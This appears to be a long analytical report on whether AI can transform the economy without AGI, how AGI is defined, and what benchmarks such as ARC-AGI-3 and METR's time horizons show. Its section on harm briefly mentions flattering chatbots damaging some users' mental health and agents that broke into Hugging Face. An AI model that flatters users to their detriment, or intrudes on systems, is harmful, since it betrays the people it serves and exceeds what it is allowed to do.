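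His June forecasts gave dates at which he would take an even bet. He chose 2028 for an AI system that can do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including tracking down receipts and emailing people for missing invoices. He chose 2032 for one that learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. A commenter who had worked on "AI 2027" chose the end of 2028 for the second, because he expected AI to be speeding up its own development by then.

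### Whether AGI would be enough

If the weak-links argument is sound, transformation has to wait for robots that can do manual work as well as for AGI. Most definitions of AGI cover only cognitive tasks, but an economy also needs someone to rewire buildings and look after patients with dementia. In Jones and Tonetti's calculation, unlimited free cognitive work raised GDP by only 18% when workers did not move to other tasks. People may also want other people to do some jobs, such as playing professional sport, however good the machines are. If those jobs count as necessary tasks, no AI system can ever completely remove the limit on output.

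A stronger version of the threshold claim is that transformation has to wait for superintelligence. The best reason for it is that human-level AGI might amount to a very large new office workforce, which would still have to test drugs, build factories and get permission for both. A superintelligence might find ways around these delays, for example by designing cheap robots and factories that can build more of them. Williams describes the expectation that it could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. If income kept pace, a century of growth at 2% a year would happen in ten years, which means growth of about 22% a year.

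But that expectation implies only that superintelligence would be sufficient. Anyone claiming it is necessary would have to show that large numbers of ordinary AGI systems could not do the same, and the growth models give no reason to think so. In those models, a machine has to do each task more cheaply than a worker, but it doesn't have to be smarter than every person. A million AI systems as capable as a good engineer could also design robots, working day and night. The stronger version of the claim holds only if there are important problems that no number of good engineers could solve. Some delays would also remain at any level of intelligence, because a trial that has to follow patients for five years can't finish sooner.

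Patel thought that an AI system that learned on the job might quickly become a superintelligence in practice, even without better algorithms, because its copies could merge what they learned and it would in effect be learning every job in the world. Greenblatt replied that this could take longer if each bit of learning used a great deal of computing power. If Patel is right, society will have little experience of AGI before it has superintelligence, and it will hardly matter which of the two transformation depended on. If AGI stays near the human level for a decade, and robots are available too, the weaker version allows for upheaval during those years, while the stronger one predicts that they will be fairly ordinary.

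## The view that AI can transform the world without AGI

Past technologies changed whole economies while people still did most of the work. Steam engines and electric motors turn heat or current into motion and do nothing like thinking. They count as general-purpose technologies because they have many uses, not because they have general abilities. If machines that limited could remake factories, railways and cities, an AI system with hundreds of skills and some serious gaps might do as much.

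A defender of the threshold claim can answer that steam did not cause the Industrial Revolution alone. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) accept this in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*. They found no consensus that any single technology had caused a change that large, and they credit clusters of technologies together with social conditions. But they think AI may be unusual because it is a method that yields many technologies, including language processing, computer vision and robots that learn. AI could therefore supply most of a cluster by itself.

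### Three grades of transformation

People who call AI "transformative" can mean anything from better banking software to a second Industrial Revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone divided the term into three grades. All three require a practically irreversible change, meaning one that no motivated group could undo. Nobody could now abolish electricity, for example, without wrecking hospitals and trade. The grades differ in how much of life the change affects and how extreme it is.

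| Grade | What AI could do | Historical example | Possible route through AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Irreversibly change one domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons | Mass surveillance or swarms of armed drones |
| Transformative | Irreversibly change most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Computers that people operate by ordinary language |
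| Radically transformative | Do the same, and also radically shift measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together do most economically relevant tasks, or that automate much of science |

Karnofsky's "transformative AI" corresponds to the radical grade, not the middle one. The threshold claim is unlikely to hold at the two lower grades, since nuclear weapons and electricity had effects of that size without having human abilities. The serious dispute is about the radical grade. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think AI could reach it without fully matching people, through one system or many. But they describe systems that do the *majority* of tasks, and the weak-links argument is about the tasks that remain.

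Their definitions also cover a technology's *potential* effects, because nobody can be sure of its actual effects beforehand. A system could therefore qualify and then change very little. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey of experts, used a more measurable standard, which requires AI to replace people in at least half of economically useful work, whether through one broad system or many narrow ones. In the simple task model, doing half of all tasks for free multiplies output by two to four. That would be an enormous change, but far smaller than the roughly twentyfold rise in American income per person over the past 150 years.

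### Many services in place of one AGI

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019), then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described how AI might come to do everything an AGI would do without anyone building one. He called this Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS, where a service is a task that a system performs for someone. His main example is translation. A superb translation system might need deep knowledge of philosophy, history and chemistry, and it could know more than any person, but its job would still be to turn one text into another, and it need not have any plans for the world.

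The services become comprehensive because developing AI is also a set of tasks. Drexler reasoned that if AI can gradually automate all human tasks, it can also gradually automate the parts of AI research that people still do. Some services would then produce others. One might interpret a customer's request, another might suggest designs, and others might test the product, monitor it in use and upgrade it. People would order a new service when they faced a new kind of work. *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019) argues that this comprehensive range of services would provide the generality expected of AGI.

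If Drexler's model is feasible, it removes one step from the argument that transformation must wait for AGI. An economy needs every necessary task done, but ten thousand systems can do them as well as one. The rest of the argument is unaffected, because Drexler's services would lift the limit on output only when they covered all the tasks. He also calls the whole collection a form of general intelligence. Someone who defines AGI by what AI can do, regardless of how many systems it takes, could say that he had described a route to AGI. His model counts mainly against the idea that transformation requires a single artificial mind with its own goals.

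LLMs then developed in a way Drexler had not expected. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* criticises his report for neglecting foundation models, which developers train once on a huge range of data and then adapt to many uses. The critic had understood the report to describe developers training a new model from scratch for every task.

Reviewing his own work in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler (2023) agreed that he had envisioned specialised systems, whereas one general technology now translated, summarised, wrote code and answered medical questions. He also thought that general agents had proved easier to build than he had expected. He defended his broader framework by arguing that developers still use further training and prompts to fit a general model to a particular job. This is a reasonable defence of services as a way to *organise* AI, but it gives up much of the original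 contrast with AGI because the services now depend on a broadly capable model.

### Automating office work with existing methods

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in May 2025, Sholto Douglas, one of the two Anthropic researchers whose forecast Patel disputed, said that current algorithms were enough to automate white-collar work if developers had enough of the right data. The other, Trenton Bricken, added that this would hold even if the models had no general intelligence and developers had to spoon-feed them every task. Companies would still pay for the data, because wages cost so much more. Mechanize, a start-up that builds simulated work environments for training AI agents, puts the pay of American workers at around $18 trillion a year in its launch statement, which *You Better Mechanize* reproduces.

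Douglas suggested that a developer could first train a model on recordings of people's screens while they did their jobs, then use reinforcement learning on longer pieces of work. The recordings would help because reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds. Long jobs can be easier to grade than short ones. It is hard to judge every few words of code, but easy to see whether a website works and whether customers like it. Douglas accepted that progress would be slower in subjects like biology, where the model has to wait for cells to grow.

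Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, replied that more data would change office work little unless models could also learn on the job. Both Patel and Douglas had invested in Mechanize, so commercial interest does little to explain the disagreement.

Even if Douglas and Bricken are right, their claim is better evidence that the next large change needs no further scientific breakthrough than that it doesn't need AGI. A system that did nearly all office work would meet some definitions of AGI, no matter how much work it took to train.

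Different parts of a transformation could also arrive separately. Douglas worried about a decade in which AI had taken over office jobs but robots could not yet build houses and automated research had not yet produced new medicines. Many people would have lost their work without becoming materially better off. Patel thought wages might rise instead, because AI would make the physical work that people still did more valuable. Jones and Tonetti's modest estimates of the GDP gain from free cognitive work are consistent with either outcome, since employment could change radically even if output grew by less than half.

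### Why AGI may not be a milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AGI is not a milestone* that nothing in particular happens when AI crosses the AGI threshold. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project's scientists could not have doubted that their bomb worked, and its use soon helped to end a war. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI's arrival to be less obvious and its effects less immediate. AI's abilities grow unevenly, so any threshold is arbitrary. When a company announces that it has crossed one, businesses and governments will have no new reason to act, because the effects depend on what people later build, permit and reorganise.

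Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of medical research, where whether AI can outperform a human researcher depends partly on whether people allow it to run large experiments on human beings. They think people shouldn't and won't allow this, so no increase in ability would be enough for AI to do the whole job. They also point out that the list of "economically valuable work" AI has to master keeps changing, because as AI makes some tasks cheap, those tasks lose economic value and workers move to others.

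This is a good reason not to plan for a single day of upheaval, but it doesn't refute the threshold claim. Even if AI gains its last important abilities over several years, and nobody can say when it became AGI, the economy might still need those abilities before it can grow much faster. Narayanan and Kapoor moved towards this position six months later, when they agreed with three people who co-wrote "AI 2027" that strong AGI within a decade would not be a normal technology.

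The economist Tyler Cowen also separates AGI from transformation, but he says AGI has arrived. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, he said, in Narayanan and Kapoor's paraphrase, that if you know AGI when you see it, then he had seen it. Two months earlier, he had published a blog post explaining why he expected a relatively slow take-off. Williams links to that post as an example of responsible scepticism. For Cowen, society can have AGI and still change slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor think the reverse order is also possible, with people feeling transformative effects "long before" AI is humanlike in every respect.

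Cowen's view is about whether AGI is sufficient for rapid change, while the threshold claim is only that AGI is necessary. Still, his view is a problem for people who expect AGI to transform society quickly. They have a good argument that o3 was not AGI, because it could not learn skills from experience without further training. But if they say the same about every system that fails to transform society, they have made transformation part of the definition of AGI, and no evidence could count against their prediction.

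### Transformation through harm

Jones's point about damage to a single link suggests that AI with uneven abilities can cause harm more easily than it can run an economy. Software that files taxes has to be right almost every time, while an attacker can succeed by finding one weakness.

Computer security is the clearest case so far. Williams reports that AI systems found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software in 2026. Neither those systems nor the agents that broke into Hugging Face needed to be able to manage a warehouse or look after a patient. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that such agents are dangerous only when people give them access to tools and networks. Careful control of that access reduces the danger, but criminals will give agents access deliberately.

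These events bring cyber capability close to the narrowly transformative grade, though it is too early to say that it has reached it. People will not forget how to build such systems, so their existence is practically irreversible, but their effect on security may be reversible. Defenders can use the same systems to find and repair flaws, and if they work through old software faster than attackers do, the balance could end up close to where it started. So far the incidents have disrupted particular companies and delayed some models, but they have not changed computing as thoroughly as nuclear weapons changed war.

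Surveillance could have a more lasting effect. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that a government with enough money could already use it widely, and that this might permanently weaken its citizens' ability to dissent. They said that whether this happens depends more on politics than on technology. An AI system that could only recognise faces and sort messages would be enough.

Forecasts of harm need as much scrutiny as forecasts of abundance. In 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* noted that the widely predicted manipulation of elections by AI had not happened, while the popularity of AI companions and the harm that flattering chatbots did to some users' mental health had surprised most observers. Those surprises support the view that limited systems can change how people live, but they also show how poorly people predict which changes will come.

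### What is left of the threshold claim

If "transformative" means as large as the Industrial Revolution, the threshold may be quite low. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that annual growth during that period averaged below 3% and was remarkable for how long it lasted. An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years and is 19 times as large after a century. The American economy already grows at a similar pace. If AI merely sustained that growth for another hundred years, as electricity and computers did before it, the total change would be comparable to the Industrial Revolution, even without AGI.

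But many people who invoke the Industrial Revolution are thinking of its break with the past. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone quote the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who called it a "phase transition", after which growth became self-sustaining. For AI to cause a similar break from today's growth, the economy would have to keep growing several times faster than it does now. No country that already uses the best technology has sustained growth at that pace.

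The threshold claim is much stronger in this sense. Narayanan and Kapoor answer "Maybe" when asked whether AGI could bring growth of 10% a year, but they expect the slowest sector to hold back the rest. They also doubt that easier scientific discovery would help much, because they don't think a shortage of new findings limits science. Even Mechanize, whose founders are far more optimistic, connects explosive growth with "completely automating labor", much as the growth models do.

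A temporary burst of growth would take less. Suppose AI took over half of all tasks within ten years and displaced workers moved easily into the others. Growth would average about 7% a year if output doubled as a result, and about 15% if it quadrupled. Poorer countries have sometimes grown by 7% a year or more for a decade while catching up with richer ones. Once the change was complete, growth would slow again until AI took over more tasks.

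To keep growth at such rates, machines would eventually have to do manual as well as cognitive work, but a large collection of specialised systems and robots might be enough. So the defensible version of the threshold claim is about how much of the economy can run without human labour, rather than whether one machine can do everything a person can.

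## What counts as AGI, and whether it has arrived

Anyone who says that transformation must wait for AGI also needs to say how people will know when it has arrived. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, believes the era of AGI has arrived. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports near-perfect scores for the same model but declines to call it AGI. People looking at the same results continue to disagree in this way mainly because they define AGI by different things: performance across many tasks, a human set of mental abilities, efficiency in learning, paid work, or profit.

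### What the definitions measure

The most common definitions of AGI are based on the tasks a system can do. Demis Hassabis describes AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that people can. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 essay for *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues, starts from almost the same definition. "Levels of AGI", a 2023 paper by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaces the single threshold with a scale based on how well a system performs and over how wide a range of tasks. As Aguilera Briones reports, Morris and colleagues put the leading language models at the first level, "Emerging AGI". No public system had reached "Competent AGI", the level closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

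Definitions of AGI like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leave out important details, such as which humans, which tasks, and how much time and help each side gets.

ARC Prize follows François Chollet in measuring how efficiently a system learns. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that already had every human skill but learned new ones slowly would meet Hassabis's definition but not this one.

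OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition doesn't exclude manual work. In their growth calculations, Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive tasks earn half of all wages. If that is roughly right, a system could outperform people at every cognitive task and still cover only about half of paid work.

In their dealings with each other, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) rejects this kind of standard because a narrow product such as the iPhone can also earn billions. Profit also depends on price and competition. If a rival released an equally good model for free, OpenAI's model would earn less and so be further from AGI under this definition, even though it was just as capable as before.

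### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and his 32 co-authors, who include Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, made the most detailed attempt to measure AGI. They define it as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built by analysing which test results tend to go together. They score an AI on ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points.

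| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, English usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
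| Long-term memory storage | Continually learning new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, musical judgement | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

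Anyone can apply the framework by hand, because it describes tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing questions in case a developer has trained its model on the originals. They leave out physical skills and specialised job skills, and they don't present the score as a forecast of automation.

The total is the weakest part of the framework. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its worst component, but adding the scores lets strong components make up for weak ones. They admit that a system could score 90 and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten scores. GPT-5's total puts it more than halfway to AGI, but a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give it zero because of its memory.

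Hendrycks and colleagues also warn about "capability contortions", in which a system uses one ability to cover for the lack of another. For example, developers give a model an enormous context window (the text it can take into account at once) because it cannot store what it learned last week. This takes a lot of computing power, and the researchers think it fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context.

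### GPT-6 Astra under five definitions

Astra is a useful test case because OpenAI and outside testers have published many of its results. The scores in this table, except those for ARC-AGI-3, come from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

| What the definition measures | Is Astra AGI? | Published evidence | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance across tasks, as Chen and colleagues judge it | Yes | 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4; 96.0% on the science test GPQA Diamond; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use | A comparison with ordinary people over a wide range of cognitive tasks |
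| Ten human abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Probably not | GPT-5 scored 0 for storing long-term memories; Astra can keep notes and search earlier parts of a long session | Astra's score for each ability |
| Efficiency in learning (ARC Prize) | Not shown | Fewer actions than the typical successful player on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels | Whether it learns other skills as efficiently, especially outside games |
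| Paid work (OpenAI's charter) | Not shown | 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks; 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam | A comparison with workers across most paid work, including manual work |
| Profit of $100 billion | Not shown | OpenAI charges developers $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens | The profit that Astra brings in |

Astra clearly counts as AGI by Chen and colleagues' standard, because they had already accepted weaker models in February. It probably doesn't by Hendrycks and colleagues' standard, but that is less certain, because their website gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and Astra has improved in at least some of the areas where GPT-5 lost points. On a long-context test with inputs of between 512,000 and a million tokens, Astra scored 96.3%, compared with 73.8% for OpenAI's previous model.

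Astra's notes are the hardest part to judge. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, Astra can write notes that remain available after its context window fills up, and it can search earlier context. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call this a contortion, since the memory they have in mind might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. But they award points for tasks, such as recalling a story after a delay or following a user's preferences over time. If Astra could pass those tasks by using good notes, it is unclear why it shouldn't earn the points.

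Aguilera Briones similarly tested, against several definitions of AGI, the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim under performance-based definitions, but not under psychometric or learning-based ones. Under economic definitions, the result was unclear without data on whether AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone and accepts that others need to repeat it.

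### Why Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games depends heavily on what information the testers let it keep. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. Astra's best score with this harness was 62.7%.

The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for the model. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations so that the model can keep using them. With these features, Astra's best score was 99.9%. OpenAI gave only the higher score in its announcement. It said in a footnote that it had changed two settings to better match real-world performance, and that it had not made the changes specifically for ARC-AGI-3.

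The two best scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort. At the maximum level, Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 98.6% on the Provider Adapter. With reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 35.2% and 96.7%, respectively. This suggests that Astra could usually figure out how a game worked, and that its main problem on the Standard harness was losing track of what it had learned.

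The Standard score is better for comparing companies' models, because they all face the same conditions. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. For comparing models with people, the Provider Adapter score is arguably fairer, because the roughly 500 members of the public who set the human baseline did not forget their reasoning between moves.

For each level, that baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Using the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed 51.7% fewer actions on average. This result contradicted ARC Prize's forecast that people would remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games. However, the count covers only what happens inside a game. Chollet's definition of intelligence also accounts for the knowledge and practice a system brings with it, and Astra had far more training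 than any human player.

ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but not AGI. When it launched the benchmark, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. It also notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most other problems.

### The exchange in *Nature*

People were claiming that AGI had arrived long before Astra. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (Noema, 2023), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig expected people to look back on the language models of the day as the first examples of AGI, just as they now recognise the 1945 ENIAC as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Later computers are far faster and more reliable, but ENIAC was already general.

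Chen and colleagues revived the claim in February 2026 with an argument about fairness. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their main points. They argue that people recognise general intelligence in each other from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head, so they should judge machines the same way. They also say that general intelligence has no exact threshold, though humans clearly have it and pocket calculators clearly don't.

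An extract in Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* gives some of their evidence. In a Turing test in March 2025, judges had to tell people from machines by conversation. They judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. LLMs have also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped mathematicians prove theorems.

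Chen and colleagues also answer the objection that LLMs don't set their own goals. They reply that the Oracle of Delphi, if it gave accurate answers, would be intelligent even if it spoke only when asked a question. They respond to the objection that LLMs lack bodies by saying that an alien who communicated by radio would count as intelligent even if no one could see its body. They accept that LLMs need much more data than children do, but argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a year.

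These replies are more convincing as a case for intelligence than for *general* intelligence. Another philosopher, Daniel Story, noted in a comment at Daily Nous that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, then call it bias when critics bring up human abilities that involve a body. They could avoid this inconsistency by limiting the definition to purely mental tasks, as Hendrycks and colleagues do. The chess example also works only if the final level of skill is all that matters, which Chollet disputes.

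Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, objected to judging intelligence by behaviour at all. A big enough lookup table could in principle give the right reply to anything a judge typed, and nobody would call the table intelligent. He added that people trust appearances less when they have reason to suspect imitation. Shoppers normally recognise fruit at a glance, but they would look harder if they knew that engineers had been making convincing imitations.

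Maudlin's table shows that behaviour can't prove intelligence, but it leaves open how strong the evidence from behaviour is. A table that could carry on any conversation would be larger than the visible universe, so a machine of practical size has to do something cleverer than look up answers. Maudlin replies that what the machine does might still not be intelligence, and no test of outputs alone could show that he is wrong.

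Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Gary Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that Chen and colleagues mistake an increasingly good approximation of intelligence for intelligence itself. They published a short version of this response in *Nature* and a longer one on Marcus's website. They recall a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell whether photographs had people in them, even photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded from this that the pigeons could reason like people.

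Their best evidence is a comparison of how people and LLMs rate the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, whereas the models gave confident answers. Chen and colleagues would have to take this difference seriously by their own standard, because it is one of behaviour as well as mechanism. Developers might reduce this fault with better training.

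Some of the reply was soon out of date. Quattrociocchi and colleagues played down the open problems that AI had solved by early 2026, partly because some had stayed unsolved only for lack of attempts. That objection doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis. They also wrote, before OpenAI's agents spent 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, that language models struggled with long chains of reasoning. These examples do less to weaken their complaints that models are unreliable and lack lasting goals of their own, because mathematicians choose the problem and a program can catch the errors.

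### Moving goalposts and lowering the bar

Each side accuses the other of changing the definition of AGI to suit itself. In a passage quoted in *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), Chen and colleagues say hypotheses that always predict failure just beyond the latest success are "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism". Quattrociocchi and colleagues say some people weakened the definition as commercial incentives grew.

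The history is more complicated than Quattrociocchi and colleagues suggest. They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter called this *universal* intelligence and considered human intelligence far too limited to serve as the standard, so people would also do badly by their definition. Economic definitions go back at least to 2005, when Nils Nilsson, who was not selling a language model, wrote that systems with true human-level intelligence should be able to do "the tasks for which humans get paid".

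Marcus also signed Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which relies entirely on tests of what a system can do. It covers more abilities than the usual benchmarks and makes memorised answers less useful, but doesn't examine the process behind a correct answer. If similar behaviour can hide a completely different process, as argued in the reply to Chen and colleagues, then a score of 100 would not establish AGI either.

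Whether replacing a test after machines pass it counts as moving the goalposts depends on what people said beforehand. Someone who called conversation proof of intelligence until ChatGPT could hold one has changed their standard. ARC Prize has replaced its puzzles twice, but it kept the same definition of AGI and warned in advance that passing the latest test would not be enough.

The charge against OpenAI is stronger because the company has a written definition of AGI. Its charter requires AGI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. When Astra was launched, Brockman posted that ARC-AGI-3, which tests learning to play games, was "now saturated", and OpenAI's announcement mostly compares Astra with other AI models. An expert quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* said the hype moved far too quickly from particular tests to an "AGI era". Astra may be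 as impressive as OpenAI says, but the company has not shown that Astra meets the charter's definition.

Aguilera Briones argues that whoever sets the definition of AGI decides when people can say it has arrived, which can change company valuations and hasten or delay regulation. A company's definition isn't wrong just because the company profits from it, but governments have reason to look for an independent one, just as they do when a firm writes the safety standard for its own products.

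### Replacing or qualifying the term

Some researchers would rather drop the term AGI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and colleagues, 2026) argues that human intelligence isn't general, because evolution made people good at what they needed to survive. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but an ordinary computer can easily beat him, so he is good at chess only by human standards.

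Hassabis and Elon Musk had already objected to this argument. Hassabis said it rested on a confusion between general and universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answered that real brains have limited time and memory and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is true, but most people who talk about AGI only mean a system about as versatile as a person, so the criticism gives them a good reason to rename their goal but not to change it.

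Goldfeder and colleagues propose aiming for "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead. Such a system could learn to exceed people at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. In that respect the goal is more demanding than matching people, though the system need not have mastered every human task at once. They would measure progress by how fast it learns new skills. This avoids an endless checklist of tasks, but they don't say how fast a system must learn to qualify, or how to decide which tasks are useful.

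They expect progress towards it to come from specialised systems and from the models of the physical world that LeCun favours. They think a system that predicts protein structures should not also fold laundry. But in 2026, some of the best evidence of fast adaptation came from Astra, a general-purpose language model, when it played games it had not seen before.

A less drastic proposal is to keep the term but say what it is relative to. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, treats a claim that a system is AGI as incomplete until it specifies the kinds of task, how often each comes up, how to measure success and what resources the system may use. One of his measures is average performance:

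generality = average of performance(task, system, budget), with tasks drawn from a stated distribution

For example, suppose a system succeeds at 95% of office tasks and 20% of household repairs. If nine tasks in ten are office work, its average success rate is 87.5%. If the two kinds are equally common, the average is 57.5%. With a pass mark of 80%, it would count as general in the first setting but not in the second.

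Majumdar also proves that arbitrarily small changes to the distribution of tasks can stop a system from qualifying as AGI. How worrying this is depends on what "small" means. Replacing 1% of the tasks can lower average success by at most one percentage point, so it could disqualify only a system already close to the pass mark. But if every task changes slightly, for example by rewording the questions, a brittle system could fail nearly all of them. Rephrasing test questions, as Hendrycks and colleagues advise, is a practical way to check for this brittleness.

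Majumdar also shows that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether that system is AGI. This rules out any perfect, general-purpose way to certify AGI, including self-certification by an AI system. People can still test a particular system and become fairly confident about whether it is AGI.

Defining AGI first has already helped in one dispute. Before listing what they agreed on, the "AI 2027" and "normal technology" camps defined "strong AGI" as systems that do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. They could then give dates for it and say what its arrival would mean for each forecast. Astra scored 41.4% on a test of automating professional tasks that OpenAI itself chose, so it is clearly not strong AGI, though Chen and colleagues would have good reason to call it generally intelligent.

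## Whether benchmark gains carry over to real work

A system can be generally intelligent by Chen and colleagues' standard and still be little use to an employer. Test scores rarely show whether a model would be useful, because nobody can tell from a rise from 60% to 80% which jobs it can now do. The best-known attempt to connect scores with work comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that measures AI ability in hours.

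### From human timings to a curve

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR estimates it in stages:

1. People with relevant expertise do each task against the clock. The task's length is the average time of those who succeed, or an estimate if nobody does.
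2. AI agents try the same tasks, and a program marks each attempt.
3. For each agent, METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to the length of the task, and finds where it crosses 50%.

The curve is logistic:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half for any b.

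The original set had 170 tasks, mostly in software. People needed between one and 30 seconds for 66 tasks, between a minute and 30 hours for 97, and at least eight hours for the other seven, which were AI research problems. *The latest AI scaling graph*, by Marcus and Ernest Davis, describes one of the longer tasks, in which a programmer has to match payments in different currencies from different time zones without processing any of them twice. The specification is 3,000 words, and human experts took 23 hours and 37 minutes on average.

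| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

METR's recent time-horizon estimates are much less certain than its early ones. METR can only measure a model's horizon if the model fails at a good number of tasks, and by 2026 the best models were failing at very few. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* had already enlarged the set of tasks in January 2026 and re-estimated 14 models, mostly with small changes, but the best models were soon failing at too few tasks in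 the larger set as well.

On 20 November METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*) relays a report in The Information that Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In METR's 2025 paper, the doubling time was about seven months.

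The same update contains METR's clearest evidence that models do better at some kinds of work than others. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had the designs scored by its own researchers, who considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of task, and the specialists who scored the designs had high standards, but much professional work has to satisfy people like them. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the new tasks and said the results did not surprise him.

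Even within programming, a model's horizon depends on how precisely the task is specified, so an employer can't apply one figure to every job. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee guessed that agents already had a horizon of over 100 hours on extremely well-specified software tasks, and would pass 100 hours on METR's ordinary software tasks by the end of 2026.

### Tidy tasks and few timings

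In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the blog post that accompanied its paper, METR admitted that it was unclear how the trend corresponded to real-world impact. The models of the time could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as that of a remote executive assistant.

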